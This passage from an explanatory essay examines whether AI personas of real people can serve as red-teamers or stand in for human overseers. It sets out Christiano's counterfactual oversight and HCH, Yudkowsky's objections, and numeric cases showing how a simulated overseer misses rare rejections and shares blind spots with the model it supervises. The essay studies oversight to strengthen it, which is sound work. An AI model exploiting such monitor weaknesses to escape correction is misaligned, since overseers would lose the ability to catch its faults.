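Averages also don't show whether the simulated users cover the range of real behavior. To check this, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) describes each user's behavior in terms that go beyond wording and style, groups similar behaviors into clusters, and compares how real and simulated users are distributed among them. If one real user in ten abandons a request halfway and no simulated user does, the comparison reveals a gap that an average rating would miss. The same method could test whether a panel of simulated officials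 disagrees in the ways real officials do.

### Red-teamers who don't have to be realistic

Of these uses, red-teaming depends least on fidelity. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) added personas to an automated method that writes test prompts and then varies them, which broadened the range of strategies the method tried. The paper states that it did not aim to imitate real red-teamers with those identities, and it recommends involving human red-teamers where fidelity is crucial.

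A follow-up with the same name, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), let people work with the tool. Participants found the personas' suggestions helpful even when they were not entirely realistic, and every participant developed the suggestions further. One participant wrote four personas, edited the resulting prompts nine times and found four faults. Another wrote more personas than anyone else but made only three edits and found no faults. The sample was small, so this is only weak evidence that a persona works better as a starting point for a person than as a replacement.

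Realism matters when developers want to know how often a fault will occur. If a persona's strange request elicits a harmful response, developers should fix the fault. But they can't tell from the persona whether one user in a hundred or one in a billion will make that request, which affects what they should fix first.

Coverage is also harder to establish than it looks, because one model can write a thousand personas that all try similar things. Developers could estimate what they are missing with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a human team finds 40 faults, the personas find 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The personas found a quarter of the faults that the humans found. If they also found a quarter of all faults, the total is:

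40 × 50 / 10 = 200

The two groups together found 80 different faults, which would leave about 120 undiscovered. The method assumes that the groups search independently. If both tend to find the easy faults, the overlap is too large and the estimate of the total is too low.

Coverage and fidelity are conflicting goals for a persona of a specific leader. A simulated Nixon may be a better red-teamer because it tries things Nixon never would have tried.

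### Acting on a predicted judgement

Using a simulated person in place of an overseer is an older idea than the language models that could attempt it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a version in *human in the counterfactual loop*. It is meant for systems that make too many decisions for a person to review. Each decision has four steps:

1. The system works out what it needs the overseer's opinion on.
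2. It makes a random draw that selects the decision for review with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
3. If the draw selects the decision, the real overseer receives the details and gives an opinion, which can come long afterwards.
4. Whatever the result of the draw, the system predicts what the overseer would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.

The occasional real reviews keep the overseer in practice and give the predictor examples to learn from. Because the overseer reviews so few decisions, they can spend days on each one, and the system would then predict a more careful judgement than a hurried person could give. Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, any failure happens either because the prediction was wrong or because the real overseer would have let the same thing happen.

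The reviews would supply little evidence at the rate in Christiano's example. If the overseer would reject 8% of decisions, a system that consults her on 0.001% of them would make 1.25 million decisions for every rejection she gave. Christiano expects weaker systems to need much more frequent consultation, though many similar systems could share the data.

Christiano also proposed an idealised procedure called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"). A person answers a question with help from a machine that perfectly imitates how that person would answer if they had the same machine. An overseer reviewing a long engineering plan could ask the machine whether the cooling system is safe, and the imitation could ask further questions of its own. The result is a tree of imagined copies of one person, each working on a small part of the problem. Christiano intended HCH as a precise definition of a person's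 considered judgement, extending beyond what the person could work out alone. In practice, a predictor would have to replace the perfect imitation.

The main objection to both proposals is that the predictions will be imperfect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, gives an example in a comment about this kind of system (Yudkowsky, 2015). He imagines ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again. The prediction was reasonable given what the AI had seen, but to the person it is an obvious and serious mistake. Such mistakes are most likely in new kinds of cases, which is also where people most want an overseer.

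He also worries that small errors may accumulate. Suppose an overseer has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each round of a project. A predictor that always gives the most likely response will leave the objection out, and will have a 99% chance of being right each time. Over 100 rounds, the real overseer has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of raising it at least once, but the simulated one never does. Sampling responses in proportion to their probability would avoid this failure if the probabilities were right.

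In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky accepts that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. He argues that how fast this safety disappears as the imitation becomes less exact depends on the kind of error. An imitation that was exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would probably be fine, but one that people simply can't tell from a human offers no protection against harms that people can't detect. The British television experiment supports the distinction, since viewers rated imitated politicians as authentic even when the content of the answers was wrong.

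Yudkowsky also doubts that a large structure must be trustworthy just because its parts are. In a tree like HCH, each copy sees a small piece of the problem, and possibly none of them understands the whole problem.

In his replies, which appear alongside the objections, Christiano agrees that they describe real difficulties and says he never expected perfect imitation to be plausible. He would rely instead on an overseer that is smarter than the system it supervises and can partly see how that system reasons, along with methods for finding the situations where a system is most likely to fail. He also argues that a combination of safe parts becomes unsafe only if some process inside it pushes toward a bad goal, so the task is to add ability without creating such a process. How hard that is remains unresolved in the exchange, and Christiano suggests testing it by experiment.

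### Predicting the right author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating a language model as a predictor of text and choosing prompts that make it predict the most useful things humans might write, such as good research on AI safety. The prompt acts as evidence about what sort of world the text comes from, and the model predicts what would come next in that world.

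They illustrate this with GPT-3.5. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also labelled the text as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote as though it had a solution to present. The label changed which author the model was predicting but did not show that this author was right, because a prompt can only specify that a document claims to solve a problem.

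Their most serious objection is that the model may predict an AI system when the user wants a human. If a prompt implies research far better than any human has produced, the most likely author may be an AI, and the model would then imitate an AI whose aims nobody has checked. They propose prompts that give evidence that humans wrote the text and preferably describe a situation without advanced AI. Training documents could also include dates and web addresses, so that a prompt can specify a reliable source. They consider these directions promising but don't claim to have solved the problem.

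The same problem affects a simulated overseer on a smaller scale. A prompt that asks for a named official's verdict might lead the model to predict the official's public statement, a novelist's version of the verdict, or another chatbot's imitation of the official, when only the official's private decision would be useful. The proposal also assumes that the model works as a predictor, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how far this holds after post-training. Personas drifted toward the model's default in many cases, which suggests that it often doesn't.

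### When 94% agreement loses most of the rejections

An overseer's value lies mostly in rare decisions, and an overall agreement score hides a persona's errors on them. In a hypothetical example, a real overseer reviews 1,000 outputs and rejects 80, while a persona of the overseer rejects 20 of those 80 and nothing else. The persona agrees with the overseer on 94% of the outputs but misses 60 of the 80 rejections.

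| | Overseer approves | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Persona approves | 920 | 60 |
| Persona rejects | 0 | 20 |

The two agree on 940 of 1,000 outputs, or 94%. Approving everything would have scored 92%, so the persona's skill relative to that rule is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or 0.25. The persona missed 60 of the 80 rejections.

The persona would look even better in everyday use. The overseer would also have rejected every output it rejects, so a developer who reviewed only the rejections would find no mistakes. The mistakes are all among the 980 approved outputs, about 6% of which should have been rejected, compared with 8% if there had been no oversight.

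The 20 rejections that the persona catches are probably the obvious ones. If the model would have rejected them without the persona, the persona added nothing, much as a simulated legislator may reproduce only the party line. The other 60 may reflect what this overseer knows or cares about more than most people do, which is probably why she was chosen for the role. Digital twins captured very little of what was distinctive about individuals, so a developer should expect the persona to catch mainly obvious rejections until tests show otherwise.

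Missed rejections could also become more common over time. If developers trained the system on the persona's verdicts, each of the 60 bad outputs would earn the same reward as each of the 920 good ones, so the training would not discourage such bad outputs.

### Errors shared with the supervised model

If the same model plays both the overseer and the system being supervised, their mistakes may be related, although the example treats them as separate. The model may miss a fault for the same reason it introduced it. A model that has learned a false claim about a drug will probably include the claim in its advice and then approve the advice, because adopting an overseer's persona doesn't correct the error.

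A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses a share p of the bad outputs and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, 1% of bad outputs get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, 3.25% do. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

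A correlation of 0.25 is realistic, since *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured that level when pairs drawn from 15 models judged the same factual claims. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. The paper also tested probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer, because models that give the same wrong answer might differ internally. Probes lowered the figure to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the answers were (0.28).

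Adding simulated judges helps less than adding independent ones, because simulated judges tend to make the same errors. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the formula used earlier for Kennedy's related decisions, ten such judges are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between two AI systems, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for the correlation did not. The correlations were similar when the style of the prompts varied, so giving each judge a different persona may not make their errors independent.

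Using a better model doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share an underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as they become more capable. It raises the concern that people will rely more on AI oversight just as the remaining mistakes become harder to see and more widely shared.

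These studies used factual questions and preference ratings, and none tested a persona of a particular overseer. A persona trained on thousands of the overseer's decisions might share fewer errors with the supervised model than a plain model does. Using the supervised model itself to play the overseer would still give the most reason for concern. Christiano's idea of letting an overseer see how a system reasons involves a similar trade-off. He suggests the two might share some internal structure, which would help the overseer understand the system but could also give both the same blind spots.

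### Checks that would justify each use

For evaluators, developers should collect real people's judgements on cases the personas have never seen, then compare the spread of judgements as well as the average. If the personas represent named individuals, a quick check is to score each one against a different person's judgements, as it would be for legislators. Ye and colleagues also recommend comparing a twin with a simple model based on the person's past ratings, and testing the twin on both real and simulated conversations to see whether errors come from the simulated conversation or the twin's judgement.

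Simulated red-teamers need a different test, in which people confirm the faults that the personas report and count those that other methods missed. The personas' realism needs checking only if the developers want to estimate how often real users will encounter a fault.

A persona standing in for an overseer needs the strictest test, on decisions the real person made and the persona has not seen. The score should cover the decisions where the overseer departed from the model's default, and the number of rejections in the sample matters more than the sample's total size. If a persona catches all n rejections, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, it would have to catch 60 out of 60. An overseer who rejects 8% of outputs would have to review about 750 outputs to produce 60 rejections, and one who rejects 1% would have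 to review about 6,000.

Few personas are likely to pass, so most would have to refer doubtful cases to the real person. The persona's stated confidence is a poor way to identify those cases, since all twelve simulated central bankers reported nearly the same confidence. It is better to look for cases where repeated runs disagree, where the persona disagrees with the model's default, or where nothing similar appears in the overseer's record. The tenth barrel would fall into this last group, if the system could tell that it was different. Referring cases to another model rather than the real person may achieve little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that they repeated nearly all of its confident errors, so passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

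Suppose the persona in the example referred 100 doubtful outputs to the overseer, including 40 of the 60 that it would otherwise have wrongly approved. The overseer would review a tenth of the outputs, and she and the persona would together catch 60 of the 80 bad ones. The other 20 would be among the 880 that the persona approved with confidence, so the overseer also needs to review a random sample of confident approvals. A sample of 50 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the 20. She should judge these outputs before seeing the persona's verdict, because knowing that an output has passed may incline her to pass it too.
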